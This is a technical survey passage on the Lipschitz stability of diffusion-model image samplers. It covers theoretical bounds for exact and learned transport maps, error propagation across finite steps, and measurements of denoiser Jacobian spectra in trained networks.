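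Such bounds are often called dimension-free because the dimension does not appear in the formula, but other quantities in the formula may still grow with it. If 3,072 pixel values are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the flow acts on each value separately and the true L is about 0.80. The bound for log-concave data is about 91, because the cube containing the data has a diameter of about 111. The gap is much wider for mixtures. Ten independent copies of the two-mode coordinate still have L = 745, but the furthest means are √10 times as far apart as in one copy, so the mixture bound is about 10³⁴.

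### Perturbed densities

Brigati and Pedrotti (2024), in *Heat flow, log-concavity, and Lipschitz transport maps*, drop the requirement of Gaussian components. They write the density as exp(−V − h), where V has curvature at least a > 0 and the perturbation h has slope at most b. The heat-flow map then satisfies

L ≤ (1/√a) exp(b²/(2a) + 2b/√a)

in every dimension. For a = b = 1 this is about 12. Fathi and colleagues had earlier proved a similar theorem that also required a bound on the third derivative of V. If V belongs to a standard Gaussian and b = 1, their constant is about a million.

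Fathi and colleagues also show that exponential growth in b² is unavoidable. Any map from a standard Gaussian to the one-dimensional density proportional to exp(−x²/2 + b|x|) must have L of at least exp(b²/2), because the perturbation b|x| raises the density on both sides of zero and leaves a region of low density between them.

Brigati and Pedrotti show that the class contains every smooth density that is strongly log-concave outside some ball and has bounded upward curvature inside it. The class also includes the two-mode mixture, with a = b = 16, but its bound is about 2.2 million, roughly 3,000 times the true value.

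Thin tails cannot replace such assumptions. For any prescribed rate of decay, Brigati and Pedrotti construct one-dimensional data that decay at least that fast but whose log-density has unbounded upward curvature at every positive noise level. The data consist of isolated points with growing gaps and rapidly falling probabilities. For any two neighbouring points, there is a noisy value at which half the posterior weight is on the lower point and those below it, and half is on the higher point and those above it. The posterior variance at that value is at least a quarter of the squared gap, however rare the points are. For the same reason, the noised density of two point masses a distance R apart becomes log-concave only once σ² reaches R²/4 (with α = 1), whatever their weights. A rare kind of image can therefore affect a worst-case bound as much as a common one.

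Neeman treats bounded perturbations of the standard Gaussian. If the log of the density ratio to the Gaussian varies by at most c and has upward curvature of at most λ, with λ ≥ 1, then L ≤ 2(2λ)^(e^c), again in every dimension. With λ = 1 and c = 3, which lets the ratio vary by a factor of up to about 20, the bound is about 2.2 million.

*A coupling approach to Lipschitz transport maps* (Conforti and Eichinger, 2025) weakens the convexity assumption so that it applies only to points that are far apart, but also requires some control of the second or third derivatives. The resulting Lipschitz constant does not depend explicitly on the dimension, but it can be doubly exponential in the slope of the perturbation. The result applies to a map that starts from the unperturbed density. In an ordinary diffusion model, the starting density is a Gaussian, which is already strongly log-concave, so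 the weaker assumption adds little.

*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) allows rougher densities. The perturbation may change by up to K|x − y|^β between points x and y, for some β between 0 and 1 (a Hölder condition), so it can have cusps and its slope need not be bounded. The rest of the log-density must still be strongly concave, on a convex support. Stéphanovitch proves that the integral of the one-sided bound is at most a constant C that depends on a, β and K but not on the dimension, so L ≤ e^C. The theorem does not give a numerical value for C, and the general estimate behind it contains a factor exponential in K².

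The same paper shows why one-sided bounds are needed. Its bound on the norm of the velocity's Jacobian grows like 1/(1 − α) as α approaches 1, a rate that Stéphanovitch notes cannot be improved in general. The integral of 1/(1 − α) diverges, so the cruder factor exp(∫ L dτ) becomes infinite at the end of the run. The one-sided factor stays finite because the strongest effects near the end are contractions.

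### Early contraction belongs to the noisy sampler

Stéphanovitch also remarks that the reverse drift is contractive over an initial part of sampling. From pure noise up to some positive signal level, the drift a_t satisfies

⟨x − y, a_t(x) − a_t(y)⟩ ≤ −½ |x − y|²

This can hold only for the sampler that adds fresh noise. For Gaussian data with variance 4, the deterministic flow expands distances at every noise level, including the highest, where sampling starts. In sampling time, the deterministic flow has drift x + score and the noisy sampler has drift x + 2 · score. Near pure noise the score is close to −x, so the flow's drift almost vanishes while the noisy sampler's drift is close to −x.

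Two noisy runs that use the same random noise therefore lose much of the difference between their starting points early on. For Gaussian data with variance 4, the inequality holds until α reaches 1/3, while two deterministic runs move slightly apart over the same range.

### What no exact map can avoid

Lower bounds on L follow from the data distribution alone. They hold for any function that turns unit Gaussian noise into exactly that distribution, whether or not it comes from a diffusion model.

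The simplest one uses the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which says that the variance of a function of Gaussian noise is at most the average of its squared slope. Take the component of the generated image along some fixed direction. As a function of the starting noise, its slope is never more than L, so its variance is at most L². Hence

L ≥ √(largest variance of the data along any direction)

Equality holds in this bound for Gaussian data. Suppose that the 3,072 values of an image each have standard deviation 0.5, and that changes in overall brightness account for a quarter of the total variance. The variance along the brightness direction is then 192. With unit-variance starting noise, L is therefore at least about 14, so an exact generator of such images cannot be a contraction.

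Data with separate kinds of image need a larger constant. Suppose kinds A and B each have probability (1 − η)/2, every image of kind A is at least a distance d from every image of kind B, and the remaining probability η lies in between. Starting noises that lead to different kinds must then be at least d/L apart. Gaussian isoperimetry says that, among all sets of a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when every point within a given distance joins the set. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and r for Φ⁻¹((1 + η)/2). A half-space with the probability of kind A ends at −r, so the noises within d/L of those that lead to A have probability at least Φ(−r + d/L). They must leave room for the noises that lead to B, so their probability is at most (1 + η)/2 = Φ(r). Therefore d/L ≤ 2r, or

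L ≥ d / (2 Φ⁻¹((1 + η)/2))

For d = 1 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 400. When η is small, the bound is close to 0.4 d/η, so halving the probability in the gap roughly doubles the bound. If there is no probability in the gap, no finite Lipschitz constant is possible.

Both Neeman and Fathi et al. use a version in which the gap shrinks to a dividing surface. If the surface splits the data into equal halves, L is at least 0.399 divided by the integral of the data density over the surface. For the two-mode data this gives 745, the exact value of L. A gap from −0.5 to 0.5, which holds about 2.3% of the probability, gives a lower bound of only 17.5. This smaller bound applies to a larger perturbation, since it implies that some starting values about 0.057 apart produce outputs at least 1 apart.

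Heavy tails also require a large Lipschitz constant. Neeman notes that if a map from a Gaussian has a finite Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output exceeds x must fall at least as fast as exp(−x²/(2L²)), up to a constant factor. Exponential tails fall more slowly than this, so no map from a Gaussian to data with such tails has a finite Lipschitz constant, even if the data distribution has a single peak.

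### What a finite constant means for an image model

If L is finite, a change of length δ in the starting noise changes the image by at most Lδ. The exact map is then continuous, but it can still amplify small changes enormously. For example, suppose two equally likely photographs with 3,072 values each differ by 0.7 per value (root mean square), and each has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 added. The two Gaussians have means about 39 apart, and the mixture bound is roughly e^18,800. The exact map attains this gain at the boundary between starting noises that lead to one photograph and those that lead to the other. No computer can represent a perturbation small enough to show this gain. In practice, a perturbation that crosses the boundary switches the output from one photograph to the other, and the observed gain is about 39 divided by the perturbation's length.

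By contrast, a map with an infinite Lipschitz constant can amplify perturbations only modestly for almost all starting values. The slope of the map from a standard Gaussian to the exponential distribution grows without limit as the starting value z increases. But it is 0.80 at z = 0 and still only about 5.2 at z = 5, a value the Gaussian exceeds about three times in ten million. The two-mode map has a finite constant but is far more sensitive at z = 0, where the noise density is highest.

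Users also cannot determine the constants a, b and κ in these theorems from a collection of photographs, because the constants describe the density between and beyond the examples. If the data distribution is just the finite training set, a set of isolated points, the exact map has no finite Lipschitz constant. The guarantees therefore apply to a smooth density from which the photographs are assumed to come.

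Isoperimetry, rather than L, limits how far a typical starting noise can lie from a boundary. If a generator produces two kinds of image with probability one half each, at least 68% of starting noises lie within distance 1 of a noise that gives the other kind, whatever the value of L. A starting noise with 3,072 values has a length of about 55, so a well-chosen change of less than 2% can switch the kind of image for most starting noises. Random changes of the same length are much less effective, switching the kind for only about six starting noises in a thousand if the boundary is flat.

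## What theory says once the score is learned and the steps are finite

The guarantees for the exact map assume the exact score and infinitely small steps. A real sampler uses a network whose estimate of the score is slightly wrong everywhere, and each step departs a little from the curved path of the differential equation. As with any perturbation, the effect of these errors on the output depends on how much the remaining steps amplify or damp them.

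### How errors reach the output

Let e_k be the distance between the sampler's state and the exact trajectory after step k, δ_k the new error of that step, and L_k the step's Lipschitz constant. The old error grows by a factor of at most L_k, and the new error comes on top:

e_k ≤ L_k e_{k−1} + δ_k

Applying this from the first step to the last gives

e_N ≤ (L_N ⋯ L_1) e_0 + Σ_k (L_N ⋯ L_{k+1}) δ_k

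This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. As the step sizes go to zero, each product becomes the one-sided factor exp(∫ m dτ), with the integral taken over the rest of the trajectory.

When α = 1, a denoiser error of length η shifts the next state by (1 − σ_r/σ_t) η, which is never more than η. The last step returns the denoiser's estimate, so the output contains the full error of the last network evaluation. Earlier errors affect the output only through the denoiser's response to its input, so they shrink in off-manifold directions but can grow near a boundary between two kinds of image, by a factor of up to about 452 in the two-mode example.

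In *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, Beyler and Bach (2025) compare taking the constants L_k from the exact score with taking them from the learned one. With the exact score, theory can bound L_k, but δ_k then involves the network's error at the states the sampler actually visits, which themselves depend on the network. With the learned score, δ_k involves the network's error on the exact trajectory, which training reduces because it evaluates the network on noised real examples. Beyler and Bach prefer the second version for that reason, but L_k then depends on the Jacobian of the learned score, which the training objective does not control.

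### Why a small score error says little about the Jacobian

Suppose a learned score in one dimension equals the exact score plus a · sin(kx). The score error never exceeds a, but the error in its derivative reaches ak. With a = 0.001 and k = 1,000,000, the score is accurate to within 0.001, but its derivative is off by up to 1,000. The score errors at two points can never differ by more than 0.002, so the ripple can greatly increase the local Lipschitz constant, which describes very small perturbations, while barely changing the gain for larger ones.

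With an additional smoothness assumption, a bound on the score error would also bound the error of the Jacobian. In one dimension, if the score error never exceeds a in magnitude and its second derivative never exceeds B, the error of the Jacobian is at most √(2aB). A small average score error does not guarantee any such bound on the second derivative.

In the Grönwall bound, an error in the learned score adds a term to the sum, while an error in its Jacobian changes the products. Beyler and Bach assume that the learned score has the same step-by-step Lipschitz bound as the exact one. They note that if its growth rate is larger by δ(t), the accumulated error can gain a factor of exp(∫ δ(t) dt). In their example of a learned score with no global Lipschitz bound, they add a|x|x to the exact score. If a is small, this changes the score very little on average, but the resulting differential equation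 sends some starting points to infinity in finite time.

### A sampler that fails although its score is accurate

*Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* (Zhou, 2026) shows that finite steps can fail even when the learned continuous process is stable. The main theorem concerns the Euler–Maruyama scheme, a stochastic sampler in which each step follows the learned score and then adds fresh Gaussian noise. The data lie in a bounded interval, and the learned score equals the exact score within a distance R of the origin. Beyond R, Zhou adds a pull towards the origin, −g x|x|^p, with g and p positive.

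Noised data almost never lie beyond a large R, so the mean squared score error can be made arbitrarily small. In continuous time the pull does no harm, because it only brings distant states back. The learned process has finite moments of every order (the average of |x|^q is finite for every q), and its paths have almost the same distribution as the exact ones.

With finite steps, however, the pull can overshoot the origin. Suppose we leave out the exact score and the noise, set p = 2, and choose the step size so that each step takes x to x − 0.01x³. A state at 10 moves to 0, but a state at 20 moves to −60, then to 2,100, then to about −93 million. Beyond |x| = 14.1, every step increases the distance from the origin.

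Smaller steps push this threshold outwards, but they also give a runaway state more steps to grow. With K steps, the logarithm of the runaway's size grows like (1 + p)^K, while the logarithm of its probability falls only like a power of K. As K increases, every positive moment of the output therefore tends to infinity, and so does the Wasserstein distance to the data, which measures how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Yet the probability of any visible difference between the sampler's output and the learned process tends to zero.

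The same divergence occurs without fresh noise. Zhou proves this in a corollary for the deterministic probability flow ODE with plain Euler steps, where only the starting noise has to be extreme.

This kind of overshoot happens only when the denoiser's Jacobian is incorrect. The exact Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so an exact DDIM step never reverses a small difference. A learned denoiser's Jacobian can have negative eigenvalues, and when α = 1, a step that halves the noise expands small differences along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below −3.

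The theorem rules out any proof that bounds the average distance between sampled and correct outputs from the average score error alone. It does not predict failures that users would notice, because it depends on extremely rare events. If the starting noise has standard deviation 1, a start beyond 14.1 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Zhou also constructs two learned scores with identical average error, one of which gives bounded moments for any number of steps while the other diverges, so average score error cannot rank samplers by stability.

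Another theorem replaces the artificial score with bounded, globally Lipschitz denoisers that all fit one fixed transformer architecture. The divergence then occurs along a sequence in which the weights and the number of steps change together. For any single network in the sequence, the moments stay bounded no matter how many steps the sampler takes.

### Projecting the denoiser

The exact denoiser returns an average of clean examples, so its output lies in every closed convex set that contains the data. Zhou's repair replaces the learned denoiser's output with the nearest point in a bounded set of this kind. This cannot increase the distance to the exact denoiser's output, so the score error does not grow.

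Each step now averages the current state with a point in the set before adding noise, which prevents runaway growth. The moments have a bound independent of the number of steps, provided no single step removes almost all the remaining noise. If the projected denoiser is continuous and locally Lipschitz, the output also converges in Wasserstein distance to the output of the projected continuous process. For pixel values between −1 and 1, projection means clipping the predicted clean image to that range, as some image generators already do.

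Projection limits how far states can move, but it does not bring nearby states closer together. It also leaves the exact denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser remains sensitive at boundaries between kinds of image.

Zhou tested the repair on a network with 104,388 parameters and 8 by 8 images. All the data were zero, so the exact denoiser was zero everywhere. Four versions of the network, deliberately trained to reproduce the remote pull, had mean squared score errors of at most 0.0071 and followed the exact paths closely in ordinary sampling. When Zhou started them at 35 to 46 times the standard deviation of the starting noise, the states grew by factors of 7.9 to 14.7 over eight steps. With clipping to the range from −1 to 1, the states shrank to between 2.6 and 3.7. The experiment shows that a small network can represent the failure and that clipping removes it, but it used one training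 seed and does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce such a network.

### Deterministic and stochastic steps under shared noise

The score has twice the weight in the stochastic sampler's drift that it has in the deterministic one's, and this changes the gain. Let β be the noising rate of the variance-preserving process, so that α falls at the relative rate β/2. If two stochastic runs share their noise, it cancels from their difference. A small difference then grows according to the matrix

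(β/2)(I + H) for the deterministic sampler

(β/2)(I + 2H) for the stochastic sampler

where H is the score Jacobian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the deterministic sampler contracts if h is below −1, and the stochastic one if h is below −1/2. Between these values, one expands and the other contracts. The stochastic sampler contracts more wherever h is negative, but it also expands more wherever h is positive.

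For Gaussian data, integrating the two rates from level t to level r gives

stochastic gain = (deterministic gain)² · α_t/α_r

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models*, derive an equivalent formula. From α = 0.1 to clean data, the deterministic flow multiplies a difference by 1.97 in a direction with variance 4, and the stochastic process multiplies it by 0.39. In a direction with variance 0.01, the factors are 0.10 and 0.001. The stochastic factor is zero when the process starts from pure noise (α = 0), so two exact runs with shared noise produce the same output from any two starting points, and the output depends only on the noise added along the way.

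When α = 1, the ratio drops out and the stochastic gain is the square of the deterministic gain. On a path held at the boundary of the two-mode mixture, a deterministic gain of 452 would become a stochastic gain of about 204,000. Fresh noise soon pushes real paths off the boundary, so few of them have a gain close to that.

The worst-case bounds of Beyler and Bach have the same structure. They assume that the data lie within a distance R of the origin and that sampling stops at a noise level σ_min > 0. A deterministic error at level σ then reaches the output multiplied by at most

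√2 · (σ_min/σ) · exp(R²/(2σ_min²))

The factor for the stochastic sampler is exactly the square of this, so the stochastic bound is smaller only where the deterministic one is below 1. For R = 1 and σ_min = 0.5, that requires σ above about 5.2. Beyler and Bach emphasise the ratios, σ_min/σ for the deterministic sampler and (σ_min/σ)² for the stochastic one, which favour the stochastic sampler, but the exponential is squared too.

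The bounds have no practical value at image scale. For an image of 3,072 values with standard deviation 0.5, R must be at least about 28, and σ_min = 0.002 makes the exponential roughly e^96,000,000. The deterministic bound also assumes equal steps in σ² no larger than σ_min², so sampling from σ = 80 would take about 1.6 billion steps. The bound does establish that the error from finite steps falls in proportion to the step size h. This error falls as h² for Heun's method, though with a larger exponential factor, and as √h for the stochastic sampler with a learned score.

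### Convergence of distributions is a different property

Contraction under shared noise means that two runs given the same noise move closer together. Other theorems compare distributions, often using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An exact deterministic flow is invertible, so it leaves total variation distance unchanged, even if it shrinks the distance between every pair of points a thousandfold. Adding fresh noise can reduce total variation distance, even if some pairs of runs that share the same noise move apart.

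Strasman and colleagues prove such a result for the stochastic sampler. They show that each exact step shrinks a total variation distance, weighted towards points far from the origin, by a factor ρ < 1. An error at step k of N then contributes to the final distance with weight ρ^(N−k), so its effect shrinks with each later step.

The data must have a smooth density whose score, far from the origin, has an inward component at least proportional to the distance from the origin. This allows many modes but excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface. The score's Jacobian may grow only polynomially, and the learned sampler must have enough finite moments. The theorem measures the score error at the states the sampler visits, so Zhou's example does not contradict it. Strasman and colleagues acknowledge that their constants can be pessimistic.

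They also disturbed a pretrained CIFAR-10 model at a single step of stochastic sampling and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The FID was 13.3 for a disturbance at step 0, 13.1 at step 50, 16.4 at step 80, 153 at step 90 and 304 at step 95. Late disturbances do more damage to the distribution. But FID compares whole collections, so an early disturbance could replace every image with a different, equally realistic one and leave the FID almost unchanged.

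Deterministic sampling has no such mechanism for reducing errors in the distribution. In *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add a small, adjustable amount of noise before each deterministic step. On points arranged in two concentric circles, this reduced the error from the network and increased the error from finite steps. Their theorem also gives a factor by which the error inherited from earlier steps should shrink. That factor stays below 1 even as the added noise tends to zero. But without noise the step is deterministic and cannot shrink the total variation distance, so the factor's exact value is doubtful.

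A learned deterministic map can also contract too much. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, found that deterministic samples crowd together in some regions more than stochastic samples or training data do. They attribute this to an inaccurate score at high noise levels, combined with the dynamics of the deterministic sampler.

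### Changing the target distribution

Changing the data distribution also changes the exact score, and the difference between the old and new scores enters the Grönwall bound in the same way as a network error. Feeding the same noise to both exact maps pairs samples from the two distributions, so the average distance between paired outputs is at least the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. In one dimension, the two distances are equal.

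A small average change can include large individual changes. Suppose the right-hand mode of the two-mode mixture rises from 50% to 51% of the data. The outputs move by 0.02 on average, but 1% of starting values now lead to the other mode, and their outputs move by about 0.8. The outputs of the remaining 99% move by about 0.012. A small change in the proportions of the training data can therefore replace a few images completely and barely alter the rest.

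### Near zero noise

Several quantities become infinite as the noise vanishes, and they affect stability differently. *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies how the predicted noise changes with time t while the noisy image stays fixed. In common variance-preserving schedules, the noise level σ rises infinitely steeply at t = 0, so under mild smoothness assumptions the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to t is unbounded there.

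A noise prediction can change rapidly in time without being sensitive to its input. In their example, the data are standard Gaussian and the exact noise prediction is σ_t x. As σ_t tends to zero, the prediction's derivative in time tends to infinity, but its derivative in x, which is σ_t, tends to zero. Differentiating with respect to σ instead of time gives x, so the singularity comes from the noise schedule.

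For data with variance c in some direction, the slope of the noise prediction in x is σ/(α²c + σ²). If c = 0, the slope is 1/σ, which tends to infinity as σ goes to 0. This steep slope makes a DDIM step contract differences, multiplying them by σ_r/σ_t when it moves from noise level σ_t to a smaller σ_r.

Yang and colleagues reduced the time singularity by giving the network the same time value across groups of neighbouring low noise levels. This also made the network less sensitive to its input in practice. For an input perturbation of scale 0.2, the standard model's error in the predicted clean image was 42% larger than their model's.

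Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models*, treat the data as a finite training set and examine both ends of the sampling run. At zero noise, the exact reverse step returns the nearest training example. This function is constant except where two examples are equally near, where it jumps, so its gain is zero almost everywhere and unbounded at those boundaries. They regard this singularity as inherent in diffusion models.

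A sampler that works from predicted noise divides by α, which is zero at full noise, but this singularity is removable because the denoiser tends to the mean of the training images. Near full noise, the division still magnifies network errors. A deterministic step from α = 0.01 to α = 0.1 multiplies an error in the predicted noise by about nine.

Many analyses avoid the singularity at zero noise by stopping the run early, at σ_min. The sampler then targets a blurred version of the data, at a Wasserstein distance of at most σ_min√d from the original in d dimensions. For images with 3,072 values and σ_min = 0.002, this bound is 0.11, or about 0.4% of a typical image's Euclidean norm of 28. If the data are bounded, the blurring also makes the global Lipschitz constant finite. Halving σ_min halves the bound on the blurring error but quadruples the exponent in Beyler and Bach's bound.

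## Sensitivity measured in trained networks

Training reduces a network's average error but does not control its Jacobian, so theory alone cannot determine how sensitive a trained sampler is. Researchers have therefore measured sensitivity by differentiating the denoiser, a single sampler step, or the whole sampling map. These measurements can differ because a large gain in the denoiser may have little effect on a small step, and later steps may cancel the amplification from an earlier one.

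### How to find the gains of a very large Jacobian

A denoiser for 256 by 256 colour images has a Jacobian with 196,608 rows and columns, or about 39 billion entries. Most questions about this matrix can be answered without forming it, using only its products with a few vectors. The Jacobian-vector product Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. Automatic differentiation computes it by carrying the derivative through the network layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations. Backpropagation computes products with the transposed Jacobian, Jᵀu.

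Finite differences require no differentiation. The experimenter evaluates the network at x and at x + δv, subtracts the outputs and divides by δ. Dividing by a very small δ magnifies rounding errors, but a large δ gives an average slope over the interval, which can hide a narrow peak like the one at the boundary in the two-mode example.

Multiplying J by random unit vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the results gives the mean squared singular value, whose square root is the typical gain. Random vectors rarely point along the few most sensitive directions, so finding the largest gain requires a search. Power iteration starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by J and rescales it to length 1. Each round increases the component along the direction with the largest eigenvalue relative to the others. If the two largest eigenvalues are 5 and 4.5, ten rounds reduce the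 ratio of the second component to the first to about 0.35 of its starting value, so the method can take many rounds when eigenvalues are close together.

For a symmetric matrix, the largest absolute eigenvalue equals the largest gain, which is the largest singular value, but for other matrices it may be far smaller. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, but it stretches one direction by about 10. To find the largest singular value of a nonsymmetric Jacobian J, the experimenter has to alternate products with J and Jᵀ.

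Randomized singular value decomposition finds several leading singular values at once. It multiplies J by a batch of random vectors and constructs perpendicular unit vectors that span the results. It then multiplies Jᵀ by these unit vectors to get a much smaller matrix, which can be decomposed exactly. The same method works for the whole sampling map if the program differentiates through every step of the sampler.

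All these methods measure a map's gain only near chosen inputs. Apart from numerical error, each measured gain is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant, so these methods can disprove a claim that a map contracts everywhere but cannot prove it. In the two-mode example, about 6 starting values in 10,000 have a slope above 100, so a test at 100 random starting values would find none of them about 94% of the time.

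### The leading eigenvalues of the denoiser

Early measurements mostly described one network at a time. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in 2023 that relatively few of a trained denoiser's shrinkage factors are large. In 2024, Hila Manor and Tomer Michaeli used power iteration to find the directions in which a denoiser's estimate is most uncertain.

*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three image generators of the SiT family, all trained on the ImageNet photograph collection at 256 by 256 pixels. SiT-S is small, SiT-XL is much larger, and the third is SiT-XL trained with REPA, which aligns the network's internal features with those of another vision model. All three work on a compressed version of the image with 4,096 values.

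Graikos and colleagues tested the networks without running a sampler. At each of 19 noise levels, they added noise to 100 validation images and searched for the ten leading eigenvectors, using ten rounds of power iteration and finite differences with a perturbation of length 1. The mean and maximum of the measured eigenvalues rose from SiT-S to SiT-XL to SiT-XL with REPA, as did the models' image quality. The differences in eigenvalues were clearest at high and middle noise levels, but the three networks' denoising errors hardly differed.

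Better generators therefore had more sensitive denoisers in the leading directions. This agrees with the exact theory, in which the denoiser's eigenvalues measure the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. A small network that gives nearly the same blurred estimate for all neighbouring noisy images has small eigenvalues because it misses differences between possible images. Its average error can still be similar because that error depends on all 4,096 directions, and the test measured only ten.

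At low noise, the test can miss sharp boundaries between nearby images because its perturbation is large enough that it measures an average slope over a wide interval. These models mix image and noise with α = t and σ = 1 − t, so at t = 0.95 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 along any direction, and a perturbation of length 1 is 20 times as large. At high noise, where the models differed most, the perturbation is about the size of the noise along one direction.

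### From denoiser eigenvalues to step gains

For this noise schedule, a DDIM step is also an Euler step of the flow. If the step increases t by h, it gives the denoiser's estimate a weight of h/(1 − t) and the current state the remaining weight. A direction with denoiser eigenvalue λ therefore has step gain

1 + (λ − 1) h/(1 − t)

as long as this number is positive. The threshold for expansion is λ = 1 at every noise level and for every step size.

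The gain per step from a given eigenvalue depends on the number of steps. At t = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 5 gives a gain of 1.032 if the sampler takes 250 equal steps and 1.4 if it takes 20. The sampler applies the smaller gain more times, so the smaller gain is not evidence of a more stable map. If the eigenvalue stayed at 5 along a fixed direction from t = 0.4 to t = 0.6, infinitely small steps would amplify a difference by a total of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5.1. Graikos and colleagues measured each noise level separately and did not follow a direction from one level to the next, so their measurements do not establish such a total.

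### Negative eigenvalues and asymmetry

The exact denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network's Jacobian has both properties. They were studying image restoration, where some methods multiply a correction by the denoiser's Jacobian and can produce artefacts if that Jacobian is wrong.

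Hen and colleagues examined a denoiser trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using 50 noisy images at each noise level. Its Jacobian was far from symmetric, and the smallest eigenvalue was negative. They also trained a small network on a mixture of Gaussians, for which they could calculate the exact Jacobian. Comparing the learned and exact Jacobians separates errors in the learned one from errors in the measuring method, because the exact Jacobian must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

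Whether a negative eigenvalue threatens stability depends on its size. With α = 1 and a step that halves the noise, an eigenvalue of −0.01 only lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.495, while expansion begins at an eigenvalue of −3. The smallest of 196,608 eigenvalues is also an extreme value, so it does not show how often an ordinary perturbation would point in a direction with such an eigenvalue.

Asymmetry in the Jacobian J affects how to interpret the other measurements. The algorithm of Graikos and colleagues treats the eigenvalues of J as real and positive and returns the length of Jv for each vector v it finds. This length is a valid gain for the denoiser in that direction, but it omits the sign. Responses of −5 and +5 would both appear as 5, although in the continuous flow −5 makes nearby states converge and +5 makes them separate.

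### Guidance changes the meaning of the eigenvalues

The loss of sign matters particularly for classifier-free guidance, a common way to make an image fit its label or prompt more closely. The sampler evaluates the network with and without the label and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. For guidance strength w, the denoiser Jacobian becomes

w J_label − (w − 1) J_no label

so w = 1 means no guidance. Graikos and colleagues repeated their test with w = 4 and found larger differences between the three models, in the same order as before.

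A guided denoiser is not the average of possible clean images under any single distribution, so its Jacobian need not be a covariance matrix, even if the estimates with and without the label are both exact. Suppose the eigenvalue in some direction is 2 without the label, because the image could still belong to either of two classes, and 0.5 with the label, which removes most of that uncertainty. At w = 4, the guided eigenvalue is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 2 = −4.

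The continuous flow contracts strongly in this direction. A finite step that gives the denoiser a weight of 0.1 multiplies the difference by 0.5, but a step with a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.5, which reverses and enlarges it. Measurements of length alone would give a value of 4, so they could not distinguish this overshoot from the ordinary expansion caused by an eigenvalue of +4. They show that guidance makes the denoiser respond more strongly in the directions tested, but not that the guided flow expands there.

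### Training for larger eigenvalues

The three pretrained models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot show whether larger eigenvalues cause better images. Graikos and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the objective, which they call a residual regularizer.

Let r be the denoiser's estimate minus the true clean image. The method subtracts δr from the noisy input, where δ is small, and trains the network to recover the same clean image from the altered input. To first order, the new error is r − δJr, where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. This error vanishes if J multiplies r by 1/δ, so training with a small δ favors a large response along the current error. For an exact denoiser, the mean squared error along each eigenvector of J is proportional to its eigenvalue, so this training acts mainly on the leading eigenvectors without searching for them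 at every step.

In the ImageNet experiments, the target gain was a multiple of a running estimate of the current gain, and the perturbation kept only the largest 5% of the error's values. A second regularizer added random noise to the input instead. It penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which discourages sensitivity in every direction.

Both improved FID (lower is better) at moderate strength. The table gives the results for 50,000 images, without guidance.

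| Training of SiT-S | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.78 |
| Residual regularizer, target multiple 5 | 54.43 |
| Residual regularizer, target multiple 10 | 56.75 |
| Random regularizer, weight 0.1 | 56.07 |
| Random regularizer, weight 1 | 63.19 |
| Both, with multiple 5 and weight 0.1 | 52.43 |

The residual regularizer raised the leading eigenvalues. The random regularizer left the ten leading eigenvalues almost unchanged at weight 0.1, but at weight 1 it reduced them under guidance, and quality fell. Plausibly, a good denoiser responds strongly in a few directions that matter for images and weakly in the rest. The residual regularizer also improved a larger SiT model, from 41.12 to 36.82, and a convolutional network, from 60.76 to 55.10.

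These experiments support a causal link more strongly than the first comparison, but the link has limits. A multiple of 10 was worse than a multiple of 5. A version that rewarded the response along the error directly, without the task of recovering the clean image, raised the FID to about 65. The data fix the exact Jacobian, so a regularizer can help only by correcting a response that is too weak. Graikos and colleagues also found that the residual-trained model gained less from guidance, and they suspect that its greater sensitivity lets errors accumulate during sampling. All the FID values come from a 250-step stochastic sampler, so they do not measure the stability of deterministic sampling.

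### Gains above 1 in single steps

Li and Zeng, whose certificate guarantees contraction for some DDIM steps, also measured whether the steps of a working sampler have gains below 1.

Li and Zeng used EDM2, an image model (Karras et al., 2024), with DPM-Solver++, a deterministic solver that needs few steps. With 6 network evaluations, the estimated local Lipschitz constants rose above 1 in parts of the run under both noise schedules they tried, with peaks of about 24. With 100 evaluations, the estimates stayed near or above 1 for much of the run. Li and Zeng do not state which directions they tested, how large the perturbations were or how many images they used, so the values could be worst-case gains, gains for random perturbations or something in between.

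The solver also differs from the one in the certificate. A DDIM step uses one denoiser output, while most DPM-Solver++ steps combine several and can extrapolate from them. With DPM-Solver++, the gain therefore depends on whether the experimenter also perturbs the outputs stored from earlier steps.

A peak of 24 is large for a single step. A DDIM step that cuts the noise to a fifth, with α = 1, would need a denoiser eigenvalue of about 30 to produce it. An exact denoiser has such an eigenvalue if, for example, the clean image is equally likely to be either of two images 11σ apart. If these are the only two candidates, the noise has to move the state about 5.5 standard deviations from one towards the other, which is very rare. Peaks of this size on ordinary runs would suggest many competing images, an inexact network Jacobian or extrapolation by the solver, and the published estimates cannot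 separate these causes.

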